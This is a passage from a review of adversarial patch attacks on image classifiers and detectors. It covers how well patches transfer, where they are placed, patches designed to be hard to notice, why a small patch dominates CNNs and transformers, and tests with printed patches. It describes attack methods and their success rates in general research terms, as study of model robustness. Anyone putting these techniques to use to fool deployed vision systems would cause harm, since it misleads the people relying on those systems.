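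On the three ordinary networks not used to train the patches, accuracy fell by 20 to 28 points, but the patches were unreliable at producing the attacker's target label, which the networks gave at most 10.6% of the time. The patches did move the target up the ranking. On GoogLeNet, it was among the top five classes for 32.6% of images.

Some of the lost accuracy is due to the patch hiding part of the object rather than to optimisation, so Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches. Accuracy with a random patch was an almost linear function of accuracy without a patch. The optimised patches broke this pattern, most visibly on adversarially trained networks, which kept more of their accuracy than the general trend predicted.

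The near-zero targeted rates on those networks do not prove that they resist patches. Pintor and colleagues call their benchmark a first approximation and say that measurements from attacking the network itself would be more accurate. Their patches also had modest success on the networks used to train them, so a stronger patch might transfer better.

The highest transfer rates come from a patch version of X-Transfer, an attack on CLIP models. A CLIP model turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and it learns from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a picture, a program compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "an image of a jay". In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained one pattern to make the embeddings of altered images as different as possible from those of the originals, which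 makes the attack untargeted.

The attack trained its pattern on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP image encoders. Each training step used a quarter of the pool, favoring the encoders that the pattern was fooling least. Success was measured on nine encoders outside the pool as the share of normal accuracy that the attack removed, so a fall from 70% to 35% counts as 50%. On ImageNet, success was 48.1% with the pool of 16, 54.9% with 32 and 99.9% with 64.

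The last jump probably has little to do with the number of encoders. The patch has no fixed area, because the optimiser learns a mask whose entries can take any value from 0 to 1. An entry of 0.3 blends 30% patch with 70% photograph, and a penalty on the sum of the entries keeps the mask small. Huang and colleagues made this penalty three times as heavy for the pool of 16 as for the pool of 64, and they don't report the area of any mask. The patch for the largest pool may therefore have been much larger.

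Their whole-image version supports this suspicion. It used a norm budget of 12/255 for every pool, and increasing the pool from 32 to 64 encoders raised its success rate on ImageNet only from 62.8% to 63.4%.

The patch from the largest pool also removed 99.9% of ImageNet accuracy from two encoders trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, while the whole-image version removed only 5.9% and 3.0%. Because the patch's area is not given, this comparison shows only that the training did not protect against a very different kind of change.

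### Choosing the position

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) varied only the position and size of the ready-made patches from ImageNet-Patch. They pasted each patch at every second pixel of an image and recorded the label that an ordinary ResNet-50 gave. For this network, they counted any wrong label as a success and included only images that it had classified correctly without a patch.

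At a random position, the 50 by 50 "plate" patch changed the label on 39% of images. If the attacker could choose the best position for each image, the figure rose to 84%. For the "electric guitar" patch the two rates were 32% and 94%. Even after shrinking to 10 by 10 pixels, the patches had at least one successful position on 69% and 71% of images. (The paper gives the area of this small patch as 2% of the image, but it is 0.2%.)

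To count toward the best-position rates, a patch needs to succeed only once in thousands of attempts per image, so some successes may be due to chance or to the patch covering an important detail of the object. The patterns were also designed for 50 by 50 pixels, so little of their detail can survive at 10 by 10. The percentages probably come from only a sample of the images, because Kimhi and colleagues report 110 million runs of the network, less than 1% of the number needed to test every combination of image, patch, size and position.

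They also tried a quick way to choose a position in advance. A separate network marked where the object was, and they put the patch over the area it marked most confidently. This required no access to the network under attack and raised the success rate of the "plate" patch on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, a useful gain but still far below the 84% reached at the best positions.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, report much larger effects of position in targeted attacks. They trained a second network, called a generator, to turn an ordinary picture into a patch. They put the patch where a heat map from ResNet-50 showed the most influence on the target's score. The table gives the success rates of 32 by 32 patches, which cover 2% of the image.

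| Network | Centre | Random position | Peak of heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 97.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 29.5% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.0% | 22.3% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 65.9% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Swin-B/16 | 67.8% | 6.7% | 99.3% |

With 64 by 64 patches, or 8% of the image, the heat-map position gave more than 99.5% on all six networks.

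There are two reasons to doubt these figures. The training algorithm places the patch at the peak of the heat map, so a patch tested elsewhere may fail partly because it is away from its training position, as LaVAN's single-image patches did. The random-position results for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 are also identical to two decimal places on two measures, which suggests a copying error.

The results in the table are best read as white-box, although Kazoom and colleagues call the attack black-box. The generator learns by gradient descent on a loss that contains the victim model's probability for the target class, and only the heat map comes from a surrogate model.

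### Patches that people do not notice

Most patches are easy to see. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, asked whether a patch could be hard to see and still reach a chosen class. Their attack makes a new patch for each image and has white-box access. It works in three stages:

1. It scores every possible position. The score is high where the network's evidence for the correct class is concentrated and where the image has a busy texture, since people notice changes less there.
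2. It starts from the original pixels at the best position, so at first the patch is invisible.
3. It changes the patch by gradient steps that lower the loss for the target and raise the loss for the correct class, with an added penalty on changes that people would notice.

The attack preserves each pixel's hue by averaging the gradient over red, green and blue and then multiplying the pixel's three colour values by the same factor. For example, a pixel of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) might darken to (0.72, 0.36, 0.18). Only the valid pixel range limits the size of the change.

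For comparison, Dutta and Zhang ran projected gradient descent inside a mask, with a cap of 16/255 on the change to each pixel value. Both attacks changed only an 84 by 84 pixel region, 14% of the image, and targeted the class "toaster" on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, one from each ImageNet class.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin Tiny | Swin Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' method | 99.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
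| LaVAN | 100% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Masked projected gradient descent | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 70.5% |
| IAP | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The high rates for the masked attack fit the linear rule from the previous section. Changing 14% of the values by 16/255 should move a linear score as far as changing every value by about 0.009. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on Inception v3 needed an average of only 0.006. The rule does not explain the lower rate on Swin Base, the larger of the two transformers.

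People could still see the patch despite the cap. Dutta and Zhang asked 28 people with a background in machine learning to pick out the altered image in each of 20 pairs. They were right 94.5% of the time for the masked attack and 4.2% for IAP. The IAP figure is far below the 50% that forced guessing would give because participants could also answer that both images looked clean. A change of 16/255 is visible on a smooth surface, but a larger change in a busy texture may not be. The two attacks differ in several ways, though, so this test does not separate the effect of position from that of colour.

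Smaller patches made the attack less successful. On Swin Base, Dutta and Zhang found a success rate of 99.4% when the patch covered 14% of the image and 72.2% when it covered 2%. The rate was at least 90.7% for patches covering 4% or more. The smaller patches were also easier to see, because the optimiser had to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. At the full patch size, the choice of target class made almost no difference. On ResNet-50, the success rates for "iPod", "baseball" and "toaster" were all between 99.3% and 99.6%, though none of these is a whole-scene class like "volcano".

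One variant of the attack does not need the victim network's gradients. It builds the patch on ResNet-50 and then refines it with up to 12,000 queries to the victim. Across five victim networks, it caused misclassification on 89% to 97% of images. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a specific label such as "toaster".

### Convolutional networks and transformers

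Vision transformers divide an image into small squares and combine information across all of them from the first layer, whereas convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels first. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested the ImageNet-Patch patches on eight convolutional networks and two transformers, using 5,000 images. The targeted success rate was 58.0% on SqueezeNet, one of the networks used to train the patches, 7.0% on ResNet-50, and 0.7% on the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. The patches lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 82.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 78.3% to 46.5% on VGG-16.

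The patches were trained only on convolutional networks, so the test on transformers mainly measures transfer to a different design and doesn't show that transformers resist patches. In white-box tests, by contrast, Dutta and Zhang's patches made both Swin transformers predict the target class on more than 99% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50 and VGG16. Kazoom and colleagues' larger patches had similar success on both kinds of network.

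Differences in training also complicate comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks. The review *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that when Bai and colleagues trained a transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar capacity in the same way in 2021, the difference in robustness to gradient attacks and texture patches disappeared. Earlier comparisons had trained the transformers with stronger data augmentation.

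*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional object detectors also fooled transformer classifiers. It leaves a comparison with ordinary patches and random noise to future work, so some of the errors may have come simply from covering part of the image.

Patches transfer better when the image is noisy. Kumar and Agarwal added three kinds of random noise to the patched images, and targeted success rose from 7.0% to between 28% and 30% on ResNet-50, and from 0.7% to between 4% and 6% on ViT-B/16. Noise alone would rarely produce a specific label out of 1,000. More likely, it weakens the evidence for the correct class, so a patch that fails on a clean image can produce the target label on a noisy one. Tests on clean images may therefore underestimate how often transferred patches succeed on images from a poor camera.

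### Which results can be compared

Where a row of the table covers several networks or patches, it gives the range.

| Experiment | Area | Access | Universal | Aim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, plain patch | About 10% | White-box | Yes | Targeted | About 90% |
| Brown and colleagues, disguised patch | About 35% | White-box | Yes | Targeted | About 90% |
| Karmon and colleagues, one image, unrestricted values | 2% | White-box | No | Targeted | 91% |
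| Karmon and colleagues, unrestricted values | 2% | White-box | Yes | Targeted | 89% |
| Karmon and colleagues, valid pixels | 2% | White-box | Yes | Targeted | 74.1% |
| Pintor and colleagues, training networks | 5% | White-box | Yes | Targeted | 25.6% to 61.0% |
| Pintor and colleagues, three unseen ordinary networks | 5% | Transfer | Yes | Targeted | 1.7% to 10.6% |
| Kumar and Agarwal, two transformers | 5% | Transfer | Yes | Targeted | 0.7% |
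| Kimhi and colleagues, random position | 5% | Transfer | Yes | Untargeted | 32% to 39% |
| Kimhi and colleagues, best position | 5% | Transfer, then queries | Pattern only | Untargeted | 84% to 94% |
| Huang and colleagues | Not reported | Transfer | Yes | Untargeted | 48.1% to 99.9% |
| Kazoom and colleagues, heat-map position | 2% | Probably white-box | Unclear | Targeted | 33.4% to 99.7% |
| Dutta and Zhang, masked gradient descent | 14% | White-box | No | Targeted | 70.5% to 98.8% |
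| Dutta and Zhang, IAP | 14% | White-box | No | Targeted | 99.1% to 99.6% |
| Dutta and Zhang, IAP on Swin Base | 2% | White-box | No | Targeted | 72.2% |

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same experiment. IAP and masked gradient descent were tested on the same images and networks, with the same target and patch area. LaVAN's two universal rows differ only in whether the pixel values had to be valid, and the two position rows used the same patches on the same network.

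The ImageNet-Patch rows and the row for transformers are also roughly comparable, because both studies used the same patches. The studies got similar rates on the networks they both tested (for example, 43.1% and 46.1% for ResNet-18).

Comparing the first row with LaVAN's valid-pixel row is much less reliable. The toaster patch covers five times the area, but it also had to work when rotated and resized, and its rate was measured at random positions with a single target. LaVAN's patch was upright in one corner, and its rate is an average over 14 targets.

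LaVAN's 74.1% and IAP's 72.2%, both with patches covering 2% of the image, are close only by coincidence. LaVAN used one patch for every image and did not limit how conspicuous it was, while IAP made a new patch for each image and designed it partly to be hard to notice. Huang and colleagues' result cannot be compared with the others in the table until someone measures the area of their masks.

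## Why a small patch can decide the output

A patch covering 2% of a photograph can decide a network's output even though the other 98% of the pixels are unchanged and often still show the whole object. The reason is not obvious, and researchers have looked for it in how strongly the patch registers as an object, how networks combine local evidence, and what kind of pattern training on many images produces.

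### The patch as the most salient object

Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effect to the way image classification is set up. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn to detect the most salient, or most noticeable, one. On their account, a patch determines the label because it is much more salient than any real object. They predict that models that label each object or region separately will label a toaster patch as a toaster, and that the patch will not affect the rest of the picture.

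Karmon and colleagues tested the salience idea by repairing patched images. They took an image of a killer whale that the network labelled "baseball" because of the patch, and ran gradient steps over the entire image, patch included, until the label returned to "killer whale". They then mapped the repair by adding up the size of the steps at each pixel. For the whale, much of the repair fell inside the patch, but much also fell on the whale's body. For a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the repair hardly touched the patch and mostly strengthened the front of the car.

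They then repaired 2,800 images with a patch in the bottom-right corner. In each map they found the most active window of 42 by 42 pixels, the size of the patch, and checked whether it overlapped the patch. The table shows how often the two overlapped.

| Patch values | Direction of repair | Window with the largest single value | Window with the largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
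| Unrestricted | Away from the target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixels | Towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixels | Away from the target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A window placed at random would overlap the corner patch 2.7% of the time. Most of the figures are well below that, and the two highest are about twice as large. Random placement overstates the overlap to expect, though, because the objects in these photographs tend to be near the centre and the gradient in a corner would normally be small.

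Karmon and colleagues conclude that the patch is often not salient to the network at all. That doesn't follow, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change from the current image, and a patch may already be far past the point where small changes matter. Take a classifier with one patch pixel p and one object pixel x:

- toaster score = 10 × (p or 0.5, whichever is smaller)
- banana score = 6x

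With p = 1 and x = 0.7, "toaster" scores 5 and "banana" scores 4.2. Darkening p slightly has no effect, so its gradient is zero, and the repair only brightens x to 0.84, where "banana" leads by 5.04 to 5. Turning p black would cut the toaster score to 0. The gradient map is blank at the patch even though the patch is the strongest object in the picture and the only cause of the error.

The repair test shows that strengthening the original object is often the most efficient way to undo the error in small steps, but the test cannot show how much the patch contributed.

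### Explanation maps that point elsewhere

Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining a classifier's output, comes closer to measuring contribution. It takes the features from a late convolutional layer, multiplies each one by the average gradient of the class score for that type of feature, then adds up the results at each position and discards negative totals. A strongly activated feature can therefore produce a high value on the resulting heatmap even where the plain pixel gradient is small.

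Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used this method on VGG19. They put a 64 by 64 patch, covering 8.2% of the image, in the top-left corner of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and assigned each photograph a random target class. With ordinary patches, the network predicted the target class 99.98% of the time, and the patch area contained 76.26% of the heat in the heatmap, which looks like good evidence for salience.

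They then added a second term to the attack's loss that penalized the share of heat inside the patch. The new patches contained 6.80% of the heat, less than they would if it were spread evenly over the map, and still made the classifier output the target class on 77.88% of images. In an untargeted version, the patch's share of heat fell from 50.87% to 2.61%, and the attack succeeded at least as often as before.

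Subramanya and colleagues argue that the map must be wrong, since the attacker changed nothing outside the patch. The map does misidentify the pixels that caused the error, but it may still correctly show where the evidence sits in the late layer. Features elsewhere on the grid also depend on the patch's pixels, and the penalty favors an attack that puts its evidence there. Either way, a strong patch need not show up on the map, although hiding it weakened this attack by 22 percentage points.

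The tuned patches also misled a method that covers a small square of the image and records how the output changes. Unlike a gradient, this method changes the image, but its square measures only 11 by 11 pixels, or 3% of the patch's area. The remaining 97% may be enough to keep the wrong label. Replacing the whole patch with the image's original pixels would restore the original output by definition. That proves the patch is the cause, but it doesn't show how the effect travels through the network.

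### How an average lets a few values win

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) followed that effect to the last layers of ResNet-50. For a 224 by 224 image, the network's final convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers describing what the network has detected around each position. The network averages the 49 vectors, and a linear layer turns the average into logits. Applying the linear layer to each vector first and then averaging the results gives the same logits, so each position has its own local logits and prediction.

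They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with a patch covering 3% of the pixels, and did the same with CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Wrong local predictions, no patch | Wrong local predictions, with patch | Wrong final outputs, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

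A small patch corrupts so many positions partly because each position has a large receptive field, the area of the image it depends on. Each output of a 3 by 3 filter depends on a 3 by 3 area of the image. A second such filter, applied to those outputs, widens the area to 5 by 5, and the area grows faster in layers that skip positions. By the end of ResNet-50 it measures 483 by 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the photograph. Every position on the final grid can therefore respond to a patch anywhere in the image.

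The output depends on the size of the local logits as well as the number of corrupted positions. Xiang and colleagues found that patches produce extremely large local logits for the wrong class. On ImageNette, the final output under attack was almost always wrong, even though 43.6% of local predictions were still correct. Most local predictions on ImageNet are wrong even without a patch, but those errors presumably largely cancel out.

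Suppose a grid has five positions, and the correct class leads the attacker's class by 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4. A patch that changes only the third lead, from 5 to −30, lowers the average to −3, so the attacker's class wins even though the other four positions still favour the correct one. The median would have stayed at 4, but one position can outweigh the others in an average because nothing limits how large a single logit can be.

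Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, worked out how large the values have to be. Let R be the largest change that the patch makes to any feature vector, divided by the average length of the vectors in the clean image. If the patch changes k of the 49 vectors equally and leaves the others alone, their condition for success reduces to

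R > 49 / (k√2).

The √2 comes from the attacker's best case, in which each change points directly away from the correct class and towards the target. An attack needs an R of only 0.7 if it reaches all 49 vectors, 2.2 if it reaches 16, and 8.7 if it reaches 4. A whole-image perturbation can therefore succeed by changing every vector modestly, while a patch has to change a few vectors a great deal. This is the same tradeoff between area and strength described earlier for pixels.

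In practice, a pixel's influence fades quickly with distance from the centre of the receptive field, roughly along a bell curve. Yu and colleagues measured the radius of this effective receptive field in ResNet-50 at 71 pixels. From that they calculated a minimum R of 2.2 for patches covering 5% of the image, and 99.2% of the images they tested exceeded it. The ratio also grew deeper in the network, from 1.05 in an early block of layers to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39.

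These measurements suggest that the 483-pixel receptive field only partly explains a patch's influence. Xiang and colleagues note that a patch far from the centre of a receptive field has very limited influence. The wide field lets a patch have some effect everywhere, but much of the effect comes from large feature values concentrated near the patch. When Yu and colleagues capped the length of the feature vectors, networks resisted patches better, as expected if the long vectors were responsible.

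### Attention in transformers

A vision transformer turns each square tile of the image, usually 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Each token then receives a weighted average of all the tokens' values. To set the weights, called attention, the network takes the dot product of the receiving token's query with every token's key and applies softmax to the resulting scores. Many transformers also have a class token, which gathers information for predicting the final label.

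If five tokens have equal attention scores, each gets 20% of the attention. If a patch raises its own token's score by 5, that token gets 97%, since e⁵ ≈ 148 and 148/(148 + 4) ≈ 0.97. Because a patch on a transformer can increase its own weight in this way, a value of ordinary size may be enough to decide the output. In ResNet-50's final average, each position has a fixed weight of 1/49, so a patch has to produce enormous values.

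Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size that they had trained in the same way. They attacked one image at a time with a patch that exactly covered one of its 196 tiles, or 0.5% of the picture. The patch caused errors on 61.5% of images for the transformer DeiT-small and 30.6% for the convolutional network ResNet-50. With four such patches, the rates were 100% and 87.2%. Ordinary damage such as noise and blur affected ResNet-50 more. When it covered 96 tiles, ResNet-50 made errors on 18.2% of images and DeiT-small on 7.4%.

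They also repeated a simpler version of LaVAN's gradient measurements, using one gradient per image. On ResNet-50, the patch contained 0.42% of the total gradient for the correct class, slightly less than its share of the area. On DeiT-small, it contained 1.98%, almost four times its share. Attention maps also showed the patch drawing attention away from the object. The stealthiness Karmon and colleagues observed is therefore not a general property of patches.

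Alignment with the tiles mattered too. A patch placed without regard to the tile borders fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, compared with 61.5% for an aligned patch of the same size. On the smaller transformer DeiT-tiny, shifting a finished patch by one pixel reduced its success rate to 2.5%, while shifting it by a whole tile reduced it to 29%. On the matching ResNet-18, either shift reduced the success rate to less than 0.5%.

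*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one token can capture the attention of nearly all the others. In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together, and the keys form another cluster some distance away. If an attacker moves a single key into the query cluster, that key becomes the best match for most of the queries. Large weights in the query and key calculations make this easier by amplifying small changes. In the first layer of the transformer ViT-B, the relevant measure of weight size rose from 0.8 before training to 61 after.

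Ordinary gradient attacks exploit this weakness poorly. A token can affect the output through its value or by changing the attention weights. On natural images, the gradient through the weights was typically about twenty times smaller than the gradient through the values, because softmax is nearly flat when one score dominates. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a loss term that rewards a high match between the queries and the patch's key, measured before softmax. They put a 16 by 16 patch in the top-left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the remaining accuracy. The attention term in this table targets the class token.

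| Network | Area of patch | No patch | Ordinary attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger input | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger input | 0.17% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The ordinary attack in the table uses momentum. Without it, the attention term made a bigger difference on ViT-B, lowering accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%, so part of that gain came from making up for a weaker optimiser. The corner position also favours the convolutional network in this comparison. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre fool ResNets more often, even when the main object is in a corner, while position hardly matters for DeiT.

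Gu and colleagues saw attention move to patches that they had trained with the ordinary loss, although Lovisotto and colleagues argue that this loss does little to change the attention weights. Even a gradient twenty times smaller could shift the weights over the 10,000 steps that Gu's team ran. The attention may also have moved as a side effect of changes to the token itself.

An attention map alone cannot show whether the captured attention causes the error. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that works on tables of data. In the first layer, two of its attention heads, the units that each compute a separate set of weights, had equally concentrated attention, but removing one had a large effect on the output and removing the other had almost none.

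Experiments that change the attention provide stronger evidence. Gu and colleagues divided the scores by a constant T greater than 1 before applying softmax. In the five-token example, T = 2 reduces the patch's share from 97% to 75%. This smoothing made transformers harder to fool and rarely lowered their accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, a network that uses tiles but no attention, and the patch fooled it on 31% of images, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local windows, were about as robust as convolutional networks. That advantage seems to disappear with larger patches, since Dutta and Zhang's patches worked about as well on Swin as on ResNet-50.

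Later work largely accepts this account. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes patches as steering the class token by inflating the attention to their own token. *PatchGuard* (2025), an anomaly-detection method that shares only its name with the earlier work, reports that attacks were less effective on images where attention was spread over more tokens, though its evidence does not concern patches specifically. *SteerTrace* (2026) describes a more exact test for models that predict video and choose actions. It changes individual neurons or groups of tokens during an attack, reruns the model, and measures how much of the attacker's intended effect disappears. Using the same procedure on patched photographs would separate the effect of attention from that of values much better than a map can.

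### What training on many images adds

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* gives a partial account of what a patch's pattern contains, though it studies perturbations that cover the whole image. It compares universal perturbations with those made for a single image. Both kinds were targeted and had the same norm budget. The main experiments used ResNet-18 and a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

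To find which parts of a universal perturbation are most effective, the study cut out 64 random 80-by-80-pixel squares and tested each alone. The squares with the highest success rates were those in which a person could best recognise the target class, such as a bird or a cat's head. For L2 perturbations, the study first scaled all the squares to the same norm so that none would succeed simply because it made a larger change. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas single-image perturbations fell to the 10% level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

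Another experiment measured how much perturbations contain the patterns that networks normally use to recognise a class. Researchers gave each photograph a random new label, added a perturbation that made a network predict that label, and trained a new network only on the relabelled images. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be perturbed and labelled "bird", so the new network could learn about birds only from the perturbations. It classified 74.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly when trained with single-image perturbations, and 23.2% when trained with universal ones.

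Accuracy fell as each perturbation was shared across more images, from 74.5% for one image to 57.1% for two, 34.3% for sixteen and 21.8% for thirty-two. Single-image perturbations therefore seem to use many subtle patterns that do correlate with the class, while universal ones use a few that work against any background. Part of the gap may arise because a network can memorise a perturbation that recurs in many training images without learning anything else about the class. But universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks, which fits the idea that they use fewer shared patterns.

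In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the logits for an image alone, for a perturbation alone and for the two added together. They used the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two lists of logits rise and fall together and 0 when they have no linear relation. To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs. In 96% of the 445 pairs where the sum kept the label of one photograph, that photograph's logits had the higher correlation with the logits of the sum.

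When Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph, the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. With random noise, the logits of the sum followed the photograph instead, so they describe the image in the first case as noise on the perturbation. With a perturbation made for a single image, the logits of the sum still resembled the photograph's more than the perturbation's, but the label was wrong. Such a perturbation has little meaning as an input on its own and works only in combination with its image. The plots for these comparisons use one photograph and VGG19, and the supplementary material has further cases.

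Both studies add faint changes to whole images, so their results may not carry over to patches. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) used essentially the same objective for whole-image noise and for a patch, and the two behaved very differently. Still, LaVAN shows a similar contrast between patches made for a single image, which are fragile, and universal ones. Both kinds were the same size, so a pattern does not become independent of its surroundings just by being confined to a small region. Yu and colleagues also report that a universal patch changes the final features in nearly the same way whatever the photograph.

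### Whether people can read the patches

The universal LaVAN patches contain recognisable pieces of their target classes, such as fur, eyes and beaks. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could use such clues. They showed 22 LaVAN images to 200 people recruited online and asked which of two labels the machine had given each image. One was the machine's actual label and the other was picked at random from the rest of the set. Each label appeared with five photographs of its class. Individually, 87% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance, and the group as a whole did so on every image.

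Those percentages are a poor measure of how well people did, because someone who is right slightly more than half the time counts the same as someone who is always right. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated from the same data that average agreement was 73.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. People would reach that average if they knew the answer for a little under half of the images and guessed the rest.

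The choice of wrong labels probably raised agreement between people and the network. Dujmović and colleagues showed participants a different set of images, abstract patterns that a network classified with high confidence, and offered four labels for each. Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when the wrong labels shared a colour or shape with the pattern. The researchers did not repeat this with LaVAN images, so it isn't clear how far agreement on those would fall.

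Zhou and Firestone conjecture that any visible, robust and transferable attack on a system with human-level accuracy will tend to look to people like its target. The evidence on patches supports the weaker claim that they often contain visible features of the target class. Those features cannot account for the full effect, since a plain photograph of a toaster produced weak results.

### Which explanations fit together

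The explanations based on salience and large feature values are compatible if "salient" means that the patch supplies more evidence for its class than the real object does for its own. That evidence then prevails when the network averages its features, and it doesn't depend on the background because the patch was trained on many images. LaVAN's gradient maps don't contradict this, because the gradient can be flat even where the evidence is strong.

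Brown and colleagues' explanation for salience is less secure. They attribute the weakness to training with one label per image, but extreme values can distort an average whatever the labels are. Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, a detector trained to report every object in a scene. One version scored 54.4 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection quality. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the score to 31.8 with the ordinary loss, and to 2.1 when the attack only redirected attention in the first transformer layer. Lovisotto and colleagues excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the damage was to objects elsewhere. On a smaller version of DETR, redirecting attention alone was much less effective and lowered the score from 53.0 to 29.5.

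This result is also indirect evidence against the prediction that a patch would not affect the rest of the scene. It is indirect because Lovisotto and colleagues trained their patches to suppress detections, whereas the prediction concerned a patch trained to look like a toaster. But it rules out any general claim that a local change has only local effects.

The salience explanation fits universal patches best. A patch made for one image can rely on the exact pixels around it, as the one-pixel shifts show, and may need no strong features of its own. Such a patch more likely works through the combined effect that Zhang and colleagues found in single-image perturbations, though they did not test this on patches.

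## Printed patches, detectors, robots and screen-reading agents

In a digital experiment, a program pastes the patch's exact pixel values into the image, but printing and photographing a patch changes those values. The printer shifts the colours, the light in the room brightens, dims or tints them, and the camera adds blur and noise. The patch also covers fewer pixels when the camera is farther away or off to one side. A square patch that is 100 pixels wide from 1 metre away is about 25 pixels wide from 4 metres, which leaves a sixteenth of its pixels. It looks half as wide from 60 degrees to one side as from the front, and about a sixth as wide from 80 degrees. Expectation over transformation prepares a patch for such changes, but only a test with a camera shows whether it is prepared well enough.

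### The banana on the table

Brown and colleagues printed their toaster patch on a standard colour printer and put it on a table with a banana and a notebook. VGG16 classified a photograph of the table without the patch as "banana" with 97% confidence, and one with the patch as "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the networks used to train the patch, so this was a white-box test. Brown and colleagues advise keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright, close to the 22.5 degrees of rotation used in training.

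They also tried the patch on Demitasse, an image-recognition app from another developer. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, more than in the banana photograph. They give no success rate for either physical test. A comparison table in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) lists a 93% success rate for the printed patch at 1 metre, but the 2017 paper does not contain that figure.

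### One patch from many viewpoints

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tests how often a printed patch works as the camera moves around it. Yuan and Zhang fixed patches to seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and photographed them from many positions. They had optimised each patch to produce a chosen wrong label from a single view of its object, using the same vision transformer they later tested.

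They compared the photographs with two kinds of simulation. The first warps the flat patch to match the camera position and pastes it onto a picture of the scene, much as a digital experiment does. The second, their own method, builds a 3D model of the scene from photographs, attaches the patch to the object's surface and renders the result from any position. The table gives the success rates.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | 3D model |
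|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
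| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The printed patches worked in a little under half of the photographs, even with white-box access. They almost never worked at close range and a steep angle, where the pasted patch succeeded 59.85% of the time. According to Yuan and Zhang, a pasted patch keeps a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when photographed from the side.

The highest success rate in the table, however, is for steep angles (over 45 degrees) at 1 to 3 metres. The rows pool seven objects, and Yuan and Zhang do not say how many photographs each row contains, so a few objects on which the attack worked well may account for most of the photographs in that row.

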